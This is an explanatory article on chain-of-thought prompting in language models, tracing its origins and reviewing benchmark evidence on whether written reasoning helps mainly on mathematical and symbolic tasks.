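# Chain-of-thought prompting and whether it helps only on symbolic reasoning tasks

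## What chain-of-thought prompting is and where it came from

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a language model to write out reasoning before its final answer. The user either puts a few worked examples with their reasoning before the question or adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". The written reasoning is called the chain of thought, and an answer given without it is called a direct answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). It caught on because it raised scores on arithmetic problems that large models had mostly got wrong, and because it needed only some extra text and no new training.

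Researchers disagree about how widely chain-of-thought prompting helps. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that it helps mainly on mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks, and many people now treat the question as closed. In experiments in 2026, however, written reasoning also improved the recall of simple facts, which requires no calculation.

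### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may be several. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each run through the model's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities by training on human writing. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes how OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, was trained to predict each next token in hundreds of gigabytes of text.

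A decoding method then picks a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output every time. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it may give a different answer on each run.

A model uses the same number of layers however hard the question is. If the answer is one token long, a model answering directly has to compute it in a single forward pass, whether the question is 2 + 2 or 13 × 17. A post on OpenAI's developer forum makes this point using 13 × 17. Few people can give the product at once, but it is easy to work out on paper as 130 + 70 + 21 = 221. A model that writes down 130, 70 and 21 puts these intermediate results into the text, where every later forward pass can use them. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, compare this to scratch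 paper. The essayist Gwern writes in *NN Inner Monologue* that models like GPT-3 have no recurrent state, meaning no internal store that they update as they go, so they have to reuse their own output as working memory.

Gwern also offers a toy calculation. If a problem takes *n* steps in a row, and each comes out right with probability *P*, the whole comes out right with probability *P*ⁿ. Small improvements in each step therefore compound. With five steps, raising *P* from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct result from about 59% to 95%. Writing the steps out replaces one hard task with several easy ones. The calculation is only a sketch of the mechanism, because it assumes that errors are independent and that nothing later in the text corrects them.

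It is less clear why models don't reason step by step by default if it helps so much. Gwern speculates that people seldom show their working in the text that models learn to imitate. A question is typically followed by an answer, so a model will answer straight away unless prompted otherwise.

### Prompts, benchmarks and the gain

A model's prompt is everything it receives before it starts to write. A zero-shot prompt contains only a description of the task. A few-shot prompt gives several solved examples in the same format, then the new question with its answer left blank for the model to fill in. Neither kind changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, whereas fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training on new examples.

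The role of the examples in a few-shot prompt is debatable. Reynolds and McDonell argued that they mostly locate a task the model has already learned, whereas the usual reading was that the model learns the task from them on the spot. Their evidence came from French-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. On the larger of two models, a bare prompt with the names of the two languages and a colon scored 33.3 without examples, compared with 27.9 for ten examples in OpenAI's original layout. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered the score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story.

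A single task is weak support for a general thesis, and on the smaller model the prompt with ten examples still scored slightly higher (25.1 against 23.5). But the experiment does show how much the layout of a prompt can change a score. This problem affects both sides of any comparison between reasoning and direct answers, since each needs its own prompt.

Researchers make such comparisons on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. GSM8K, a benchmark used throughout this literature, consists of grade-school math word problems with free-form answers. Others, such as the algebra benchmark AQuA, are multiple-choice.

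The gain from written reasoning is a model's accuracy when it reasons first minus its accuracy when it answers directly, in percentage points. Suppose a model gets 90 of 200 questions right (45%) when it answers directly and 130 (65%) when it reasons first. The gain is 20 points. This is a net figure, so the model may have corrected 50 answers and spoiled 10 that were right before. If it had got only 80 right with reasoning, the gain would be −5 points. A large gain can come from high accuracy with reasoning or low accuracy without it.

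### One problem, with and without steps

Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with two grade-school math problems. The prompt includes the first as a worked example, which asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two more cans of three balls each. The model then has to answer the second, which asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

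In the standard few-shot prompt, the tennis problem is shown with only its answer, 11. The model follows that format and gives only an answer to the apples problem, 27, which is wrong. In the chain-of-thought prompt, the tennis problem is shown with its working. Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out working for the apples problem too. It subtracts 20 from 23 to get 3, adds 6, and gets 9, which is correct.

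The two prompts differ only in a couple of short sentences about tennis balls. These sentences contain no information about apples, and they use multiplication and addition, whereas the apple problem needs subtraction and addition. The model can reuse only their layout, with the working first and the answer last. The standard prompt requires the model to produce the result straight from the question, but with the longer prompt, the input to the forward pass that produces the 9 ends with "3 + 6 =".

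Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of their five math benchmarks. For the fifth, AQuA, they took four examples with solutions from the benchmark's training set. The examples in the illustration end with "The answer is" and the answer, so graders know where to find it. The team used greedy decoding, and noted that later work got better results by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one.

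One person's prompt may work because of how that person phrased it, so two other members of the team wrote their own reasoning for the same questions, and the first annotator wrote a second, terser version. The team also drew three sets of examples at random from the training questions of GSM8K, which already came with written steps. Scores varied among these prompts, but on GSM8K all of them beat the standard prompt by a wide margin.

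Chain-of-thought prompting can be used for more than arithmetic. One of the worked examples asks whether a pear would sink in water. Its chain of thought gives the pear's density as about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, and concludes that the pear would float. This requires a fact and a comparison but hardly any calculation. Another example tracks a coin through a series of flips, and a third works out which of five places would have a lot of people in it. Wei and colleagues thought the method applicable, at least in principle, to any task that people can solve through language. Researchers have since disagreed about whether it helps on all such tasks.

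### From written solutions to a single phrase

The idea of having a model write out its working predates chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues trace it to *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), in which Ling and colleagues trained a model from scratch to solve algebra word problems by producing intermediate steps, then called rationales, in ordinary language. Cobbe and colleagues took a related approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), but fine-tuned a pretrained model. They also trained their system to detect its own mistakes, so that it could keep trying until it found a solution that worked. OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on a test on which a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

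This kind of training needs a large set of written-out solutions, which Wei and colleagues note are much more expensive to produce than plain question-and-answer pairs. When Cobbe and colleagues published in October 2021, some GPT-3 users had already known for over a year that they could get a model to write out steps without such a set.

In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, the player types what happens next and a language model continues the story. In July 2020, the game's "Dragon" setting ran on a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI otherwise offered only through a beta programme. Gwern recounts that early users of the game and the beta programme noticed that the model failed at most simple multiplications when they asked for the answer outright. The model could get the answer right when they staged a conversation with a fictional character and had the character explain the calculation step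 by step.

The record of this is patchy. Gwern's list of links on the subject, the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, has several anonymous threads from a video-game board on 4chan among its earliest entries. Players talk to the Wise Wolf Holo, a character from a Japanese novel series, in one thread and do arithmetic with Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, in another. Two Twitter posts by the user kleptid are dated 17 July 2020. In the later one, kleptid reports that teaching GPT-3 to check candidate answers by brute force, as a program loop would, "also seems to work".

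In the same year, Zachary Robertson tried a more ambitious approach, getting GPT-3 to suggest a two-step procedure for adding up the items in a list. He prompted it again when it explained the first step badly, then used two separate instances of the model, one to return the first item and one to keep the running total. This worked for small additions but had trouble with large ones. Some people were much more enthusiastic than such results justified. In July, a commenter on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2020) saw the AI Dungeon examples as preliminary versions of passing the Turing test and of solving general problems.

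These exchanges are weak evidence of what GPT-3 could do. People share the screenshots that impress them, and players could regenerate replies they did not like. Someone who pasted Robertson's opening question into AI Dungeon got a muddled answer. The game was also an unreliable test of GPT-3. On 2 August 2020 its maker, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), wrote that the game used the older GPT-2 for the first reply to any custom prompt, to prevent back-door access to OpenAI's model. He also wrote that his team had fine-tuned the game's own model on a specific dataset.

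A more basic difficulty is that the player contributes to the result. A player who asks a character for one step at a time has already divided the problem into steps, and can steer the character when a step goes wrong. The dialogues are decent evidence that a large model can solve a problem in steps even when it fails to solve it in one go. But we can't tell from them how often this happens, or how much of the problem the model could have divided into steps alone.

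People probably didn't discover the effect until GPT-3 because GPT-2 was too small to show much of it. Gwern puts the threshold at more than about 80 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues put it at around 100 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-2 had less than a hundredth of that.

Reynolds and McDonell brought the players' trick into the research literature in February 2021, crediting both Robertson and kleptid (under the name KaryoKleptid). They argued that people often reason silently before writing down a conclusion, so the training text leaves out that reasoning, and a model that predicts text token by token has trouble at these points. A prompt that brings the reasoning into the text partly avoids this problem. Some of the prompts they demonstrated made a model break a problem into components before giving an answer.

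Researchers were working on training at the same time. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an openly available model, on step-by-step demonstrations of longhand division with a remainder. The model learned the task from relatively few demonstrations, whereas earlier researchers' models had stayed below 40% accuracy with two million training examples. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues used the term "scratchpad" for the space where a model writes its intermediate computation.

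In January 2022, Wei and colleagues named chain-of-thought prompting and tested it in a controlled comparison. They took the written steps from the training work and put them into the few-shot prompt familiar from GPT-3. They then ran the same questions through the same models, with and without steps in the examples, on five groups of models. They had fixed the examples in advance, so nobody could suggest the next step or correct a chain of thought that had gone wrong. The AI Dungeon dialogues lacked this control. With steps in the examples, the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 18% to 57% on GSM8K, just above that of the system of Cobbe and colleagues. The team preferred "chain of thought" to "solution" or "explanation" partly because those usually come after the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before it.

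The worked examples turned out to be unnecessary. Later in 2022, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima and colleagues from the University of Tokyo and Google, reported that adding the words "Let's think step by step" was enough to make models write out their reasoning and to raise their accuracy. This zero-shot method was much easier to use because nobody had to write examples for each new kind of problem. But without examples to copy, a model may state its answer in any form and anywhere in the text, so whoever marks the output needs a rule for finding it.

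People still dispute who deserves the credit. Gwern writes that academic groups "rediscovered" the effect, and the pointed quotation marks are his. In April 2026, *The Atlantic* published Reisner's article *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. The title somewhat overstates the case, since Ling and colleagues had a model writing out its steps in 2017. The players' discovery was narrower but more useful for what followed. They found that a general model will write out its working without special training if the prompt calls for it. The papers then measured how much this improved results, which screenshots of successes could not show, however many there were.

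Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, developers have also offered reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) disputes the popular story that these models began with o1. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes them as specially trained cousins of ordinary language models. Results about prompted reasoning may not apply to them.

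## The view that written reasoning helps on every kind of reasoning task

Wei and colleagues were the first to suggest that chain-of-thought prompting could suit any task people can solve through language, though they added "at least in principle". They tested it on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks, and left others, such as translation, for later work.

Many readers came to believe that written reasoning beats a direct answer on nearly every reasoning problem. The papers of 2022 gave them good grounds to expect large gains on some tasks, but also contained results that don't fit this broader view. Later models have long since outperformed the ones in these papers, so the scores matter only as the evidence people had at the time.

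### The experiments of Wei and colleagues

The team tested five groups of models on twelve benchmarks. GPT-3 came in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA came in five sizes, up to 137 billion parameters, and PaLM came in three, with 8, 62 and 540 billion. The other two were UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, and Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained heavily on code.

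Five of the benchmarks were sets of math word problems. Another five, each with its own worked examples, tested what the team called commonsense reasoning. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take more than one step, such as whether a pear would sink in water. In Date Understanding, the model works out a date from a short description, and in Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In SayCan, the model turns a request into a list of actions for a robot.

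The largest models scored as follows, in percent, with gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | PaLM, direct | PaLM, with reasoning | PaLM gain | GPT-3 gain | Codex gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 | +31.3 | +43.4 |
| SVAMP | 69.4 | 79.0 | +9.6 | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| ASDiv | 72.1 | 73.9 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +6.4 |
| AQuA | 25.2 | 35.8 | +10.6 | +11.0 | +15.8 |
| MAWPS | 79.2 | 93.3 | +14.1 | +14.4 | +13.9 |
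| CommonsenseQA | 78.1 | 79.9 | +1.8 | −6.0 | −4.4 |
| StrategyQA | 68.6 | 77.8 | +9.2 | −0.5 | +6.1 |
| Date Understanding | 49.0 | 65.3 | +16.3 | +8.3 | +15.8 |
| Sports Understanding | 80.5 | 95.4 | +14.9 | +12.8 | +26.8 |
| SayCan | 80.8 | 91.7 | +10.9 | +5.8 | +2.5 |

PaLM's gain on GSM8K, the result that made the method famous, was more than twice its next-largest gain on these ten benchmarks. On ASDiv, another set of math word problems, PaLM gained less than two points, although it still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The commonsense results were better than people now tend to remember. PaLM gained on all five sets, and on Sports Understanding it beat an unaided sports enthusiast, who scored 84%. But GPT-3 and Codex both lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

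Wei and colleagues made up the two symbolic tasks themselves. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's accuracy on two-word names from about 8% to 99%. PaLM also got 63% on four-word names, even though the prompt's examples had only two words, but it failed on these longer names when it answered directly. In the other task, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. LaMDA's accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would give, to nearly 100%. Wei and colleagues called these toy tasks because the examples already contain the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new names.

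### Small models and bare equations

Written reasoning did little for small models and often lowered their scores. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, while the 62-billion-parameter version rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. The second result suggests the team's threshold of around 100 billion parameters was only a rough guide. Small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps, or never reached an answer the team's software could read. With reasoning, the smallest GPT-3 scored 0.9% on StrategyQA. Guessing yes or no would get about half of these questions right, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer.

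The team read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see how a larger model improved on them. The model had misunderstood the question in 20 of them and left out a step in 18, and the other 7 contained other errors. The largest PaLM solved many of the same problems correctly. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

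The link with model size has held up less well on newer models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) retests it on eight model families, each made up of models that differ only in size. When the direct answers came from prompts that asked for the answer alone, the gain on GSM8K rose with size in just four of the eight families. Developers have since built written reasoning into training, which may be why size matters less.

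Wei and colleagues also tested whether an equation alone would help as much as full written reasoning. The examples in these prompts showed only an equation before each answer. With LaMDA on ASDiv, accuracy was 40.1% for direct answers, 45.9% for equations and 46.6% for full reasoning, so the equation alone produced most of the gain. Equations did not help on GSM8K, where LaMDA scored 6.5% with direct answers, 5.4% with equations and 14.3% with full reasoning. ASDiv problems take few steps, so the model can derive the equation almost directly from the question. The team concluded that GSM8K problems are too complicated for that, and that the model has to work through them in words first.

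The paper's example is a little awkward. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". The equation wrongly takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points, but it happens to equal 9, the correct total, so LaMDA made an arithmetic mistake as well as a mistake of understanding. The scores support the conclusion better than this example does. Two other variants, one with dots in place of the reasoning and one with the reasoning after the answer, scored about the same as direct answers.

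### A single phrase and a majority vote

Zero-shot prompting made the general view more attractive because one phrase seemed to work on many kinds of problem. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried "Let's think step by step" on twelve benchmarks, mostly with a version of GPT-3. They then fed the model's written reasoning back to it with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final answer. They thought the results hinted at "broad cognitive capabilities" that simple prompts could bring out.

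The exact wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%, while "Let's think" raised it to only 57.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." to 18.8%.

The gains also varied by type of task. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. It rose from 31.3% to 52.4% on tracking three shuffled objects, and from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four words. Accuracy changed little on two sets of easier arithmetic problems, rising 3.4 points on SingleEq and falling 2.6 points on AddSub. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

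The StrategyQA results are harder to interpret. Kojima and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% when they asked for the final answer in a format suited to the task, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% when they used the plain words "The answer is". A model that gets 12.7% on yes-or-no questions usually fails to give a usable yes or no, so the apparent gain of 42 points tells us very little about reasoning. Kojima and colleagues themselves wrote that their method brought no gains on commonsense tasks.

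They did argue that the scores understated the method's benefits. Many of the chains of thought on CommonsenseQA were sensible even when the final answer was wrong. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which would be in a house, so it chose "house". The official answer was "child's room", which the model had picked when it answered directly. The complaint about the question is fair, but the example also shows how reasoning can lead a model away from the obvious answer the question's author intended.

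Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model reason through each question 40 times and took the most common final answer, since correct chains of thought should agree more often than incorrect ones. PaLM's score rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. These figures compare many chains of thought with one, so they don't measure the gain over direct answers. Still, they added to the impression that more reasoning was better on any task.

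### BIG-Bench Hard

Suzgun and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), drawn from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They dropped tasks on which a model had already beaten the average human rater, that were awkward to score, or that had too few examples, as Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues explain in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). The remaining 23 tasks became BIG-Bench Hard. With written reasoning, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of them and Codex on 17, according to a second-hand summary in *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024).

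Schaeffer and colleagues found that Codex's average improvement across the 23 tasks came mainly from large improvements on algorithmic tasks, such as working out whether a string of "not", "and" and "or" comes to true or false. Improvements on language tasks were mediocre, and some scores went down. The average therefore supported the general view less strongly than the range of tasks, from sorting words to understanding dates, had suggested. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* reports a similar pattern in its retest of BIG-Bench Hard, where symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when the models had simply been asked for direct answers. The gain also rose with model size in six of the eight families.

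Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned what the prompts were doing. They rewrote the worked examples so that the reasoning was illogical but still ended in the right answer, and Codex did nearly as well as with valid reasoning. Some of the original examples already contained mistakes, including one that gave −61 times −3 as 123. The model evidently could benefit from examples without sound logic, but this does not show how sound its own reasoning was.

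BIG-Bench Hard nevertheless served for several years as the standard test of general reasoning. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduces a harder replacement and lists some of the older test's weaknesses. Most problems needed only a few steps, and models could solve some by shortcuts. In a task about naming geometric shapes, for instance, any drawing with three line commands was a triangle.

### Where the gains were small or negative

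Even within arithmetic, an average gain can hide large differences between tasks, as it does on the MAWPS benchmark. Wei and colleagues report results for each of its four parts. On SingleOp, whose problems take a single step, PaLM scored 94.1% both with and without written reasoning, while GPT-3 and Codex each lost a point or two with it. PaLM gained 5.8 points on SingleEq and lost 2.0 on AddSub. On MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, it rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. MultiArith accounts for about 13 points of PaLM's 14-point average gain across the benchmark.

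A score of 94% leaves little room to improve, which explains part of this. But LaMDA had plenty of room on SingleOp and still rose only from 73.2% to 76.2%, while on MultiArith it rose from 7.6% to 44.9%. In their appendix, Wei and colleagues reasonably expected the method to help most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and making the model larger has done little to improve its direct answers. This is much narrower than the view many readers took from the paper.

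Another objection to the commonsense gains is that PaLM's largest was on Date Understanding, which requires counting days forwards or backwards. Kojima and colleagues reclassified this task from commonsense to logical reasoning, arguing that it depends less on prior knowledge. Under that classification, the evidence for gains outside mathematics and logic depends more on the other datasets.

Wang and colleagues found that PaLM did worse with a single chain of thought than with a direct answer on two benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its score fell from 85.8% to 81.0% on e-SNLI and from 84.8% to 79.1% on RTE. They presented voting over 40 chains as a remedy, which raised the scores to 88.4% and 86.3%. However, the comparison is lopsided because it uses 40 reasoned answers but only one direct answer. A vote over several direct answers from differently worded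 prompts might also have raised the scores.

Chung and colleagues made Flan-PaLM in 2022 by fine-tuning PaLM to follow instructions. *UL2* (2022) gives Flan-PaLM's scores on BIG-Bench Hard and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. With written reasoning, the 540-billion-parameter version rose from 57.9% to 66.3% on BIG-Bench Hard but fell from 73.5% to 70.9% on MMLU. The model's size can't explain the loss, because the same model improved on BIG-Bench Hard. The 62-billion-parameter version lost about 2.7 points on both. MMLU includes some mathematics, so the overall figure may combine gains on those questions with losses on others.

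A defender of the general view could reply that nobody had found the right prompt for these tasks. When Wei and colleagues tried to get models to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let a model do the task perfectly. Losses on CommonsenseQA or MMLU therefore don't prove that written reasoning could never help there. But the same reply could be made to any disappointing result, which makes the general view very hard to test.

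### Why the general view spread

Summaries of the early work tended to omit its qualifications. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes chain-of-thought prompting as a way to improve performance on complex reasoning tasks, and gives arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning as examples. Someone who read only that would expect it to help with all three. The weaker results were also easy to miss, because Wei and colleagues put the GSM8K results in a chart near the start of their paper and the results for one-step arithmetic problems and GPT-3's drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA in appendix tables.

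The main reason was probably the choice of tests. Of the twelve benchmarks that Kojima and colleagues used, six tested arithmetic and only two tested commonsense reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that researchers tested many "reasoning" methods only on mathematics. For example, when Mistral released Mistral Large 2, it advertised work on the model's reasoning capabilities but supported this only with scores on GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder math problems. If most reasoning tests are mathematical, a method that works well on mathematics will appear to work well on reasoning in general.

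Sprague and colleagues add that people then began using the method on tasks that don't normally need several steps, where it often brought small improvements. They think this encouraged the belief that deliberation should help with anything that involves reasoning. Their review set out to check that belief.

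## The view that it helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic tasks

Sprague and colleagues released the first version of their paper in September 2024 and presented the final one at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In the first version, they called the general view the "Central Conjecture". They tested it by collecting other researchers' published results and running 14 models on 20 benchmarks themselves. In both cases, the large gains came almost entirely from mathematics and formal logic. They then ran an experiment to find out why.

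### What counts as a symbolic task

They define a task as symbolic if it maps onto a natural and widely agreed formal system. Working out 12 × 4 is symbolic because arithmetic is such a system. Other examples are first-order logic, which formalises words like "all", "some" and "not", and the formal languages for describing actions and goals in planning problems.

Sprague and colleagues also describe this as two functions. The first, *f*, turns a question *q* into a symbolic expression *S* = *f*(*q*). The second, a solver, computes the answer from that expression, *â* = solve(*S*). In the cafeteria problem from Wei and colleagues, *S* would be 23 − 20 + 6, and any calculator could serve as the solver.

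Their example of a non-symbolic question, from CommonsenseQA, asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is presumably a waterfall. Someone could write the problem out in logic or build a physical simulation of a river, but there is no standard way of doing either. The definition needs the words "natural" and "agreed" because nearly anything can be formalised with enough effort, so without them almost any question would count as symbolic.

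Many tasks fall in between, so the team treats the distinction as a spectrum. MuSR, a benchmark Sprague had built earlier with others, includes short murder mysteries in which the murderer is whoever has a motive, the means and the opportunity. Applying that rule takes only simple logic, but no formal method determines whether an old quarrel amounts to a motive. A language model has to make that judgement before it has an expression to solve. The team calls such tasks semi-symbolic.

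The definition applies to the question, not to how a model answers it. A model might solve a symbolic problem from memory, or write an equation while answering a question that hardly needs one. The definition also leaves much to the judgment of whoever sorts the benchmarks.

### The review of published comparisons

The review started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICLR and two on language processing (EACL and NAACL). The team used a keyword search to find the 516 that mentioned "chain of thought" or its abbreviation at least twice, then read these for experiments that compared written reasoning with direct answers on the same model and benchmark. They found such experiments in 110 papers, which yielded 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

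They left out models fine-tuned to write chains of thought, models that could use outside tools, and methods that combine several chains of thought into one answer, such as majority voting. Where a paper tried several prompts, they used the best one with chain of thought and the best one without, which seems fair.

The team sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without regard to the scores. Written reasoning raised accuracy most on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (by an average of 14.2 points), mathematics (12.3) and logical reasoning (6.9). Across these three categories, average accuracy was 45.5% with direct answers and 56.9% with reasoning. Across the others, it rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

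Models did about equally well on both groups of tasks with reasoning, but their performance without it differed between the groups. This may be a coincidence, because the groups use different benchmarks that nobody matched for difficulty.

The team did not count the 0.7-point difference on the other tasks as a success for the method. Chain-of-thought prompting uses more computation than direct answering, and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount, for instance by combining answers from several prompts. The same objection applies to the symbolic tasks, although the extra computation would have to close a gap of more than 11 points there.

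Some results outside the three categories did show large gains, and Sprague and colleagues looked at the ten largest. BIG-Bench Hard came first, which isn't surprising given how many algorithmic tasks it contains. Another was a navigation task in which the model has to count steps. They argued that several of these tasks had a symbolic part that their assigned category hid. This is convincing for the navigation task but less so for Moral Scenarios, a part of MMLU that asks for a verdict on two situations at once. They describe it as a symbolic combination of two simpler questions, but by that standard a great many questions are partly symbolic.

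The team fixed the categories without looking at the scores, but then looked for hidden symbolic parts only in tasks with unexpectedly high scores. They don't report a similar search among the tasks with small gains. They did list large gains that they could not explain in this way, including those on a dataset for judging the quality of dialogues and in experiments where models stated how confident they were.

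The review relies on published work, which is a common weakness because people tend to report a method where it succeeds. The team reduced this problem by including papers that made the comparison only as a side issue. Researchers had submitted many of the papers in 2023, so the models were fairly old.

The review covers many tasks, but its evidence on factual knowledge is limited. Its encyclopedic knowledge category covers questions that need expert knowledge, but the model is usually given a text containing the relevant information. A small gain on these open-book questions doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model recall facts.

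### Fourteen models on twenty benchmarks

Published results come from many laboratories with different prompts and models, so the team also ran its own comparison. The models ranged from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the strongest available in mid-2024. The team prompted each model to answer immediately in one condition and to think step by step in the other. It used greedy decoding throughout and adapted its answer-reading software to each model and benchmark, so that no more than 15% of responses were unreadable in any one case, and usually far fewer.

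The following table gives the average accuracy across the 14 models without worked examples, in percent. The gains are in percentage points, and the last column gives the smallest and largest gain for a single model.

| Category | Benchmarks | Direct | With reasoning | Gain | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard, MATH, GPQA | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 | +7.9 to +37.6 |
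| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, ContextHub, FOLIO | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 | +3.2 to +16.8 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU Pro, ARC Easy, ARC Challenge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 | +2.0 to +9.5 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, MuSiQue, LSAT questions, BiGGen Bench | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 | −5.0 to +8.1 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, SIQA, PIQA, Winogrande | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 | −3.5 to +3.5 |

The team uses "soft reasoning" to mean questions that rely on common sense and ordinary language but require more than a simple inference. ContextHub and FOLIO test formal logic expressed in ordinary sentences.

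All 14 models improved on mathematics and symbolic tasks, so the pattern is unlikely to depend on one developer's training. The largest gain was again on GSM8K, where the models' average accuracy rose from 32% to 84%. The smaller Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, went from 18.5% to 85.4%, which shows that the benefit was no longer limited to very large models.

The mathematics category oddly includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models scored about 24% on it with or without reasoning, while guessing among its four options would give 25%. Without GPQA, the average gain on mathematics would be about 37 points instead of 27.6.

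One group of questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, counts as soft reasoning even though its puzzles map easily onto a formal system. These are scheduling puzzles. In one, six of eight students give reports over three days, and rules restrict who can speak when. Average accuracy on the group was 26% with direct answers and 28% with reasoning, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Moving the group to the symbolic category would lower that category's gain from 10.9 to about 9.6 points and leave the gain on soft reasoning at about 2. The overall pattern would still hold, but these puzzles and GPQA show that reasoning does not always help on symbolic or mathematical tasks. The model also has to be good enough to make progress by reasoning.

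Several of the direct-answer scores on ContextHub are suspiciously low. The options are true, false and neither, so random guessing would score 33%. When answering directly, Llama 2 got 8.3% on one set of these questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 got 23.3%. The software could read all their answers, so the models probably favoured one wrong option. Part of their gain from chain-of-thought must come from no longer doing so. However, the average gain on symbolic tasks is still about 10 points without these two models.

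MMLU Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, accounted for about three-fifths of the gain in the knowledge category. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points on MMLU Pro, by about 3 on MMLU, and by less than 2 on average on the two ARC benchmarks of school science questions. All four are multiple-choice, so the model never has to produce a fact unaided. As in the review, the "knowledge" results therefore mostly do not test recall.

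On soft reasoning, the average gain of 2 points understates how much the best models improved. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 8.1 points, mostly on MuSR, one of several exceptions the team acknowledged. Elsewhere, most gains were too small for the team's significance tests to distinguish from chance.

Two checks suggest that the choice of prompt did not produce the pattern. The team added worked examples for ten of the models, which changed the size of some gains but hardly changed which benchmarks benefited. The team also compared four common ways of asking for reasoning, using the smaller Llama 3.1 on seven benchmarks, and found little difference on average. Kojima and colleagues found large differences between such phrases in 2022. Developers have since trained their models to reason step by step when given a problem, so the exact phrase probably matters less now.

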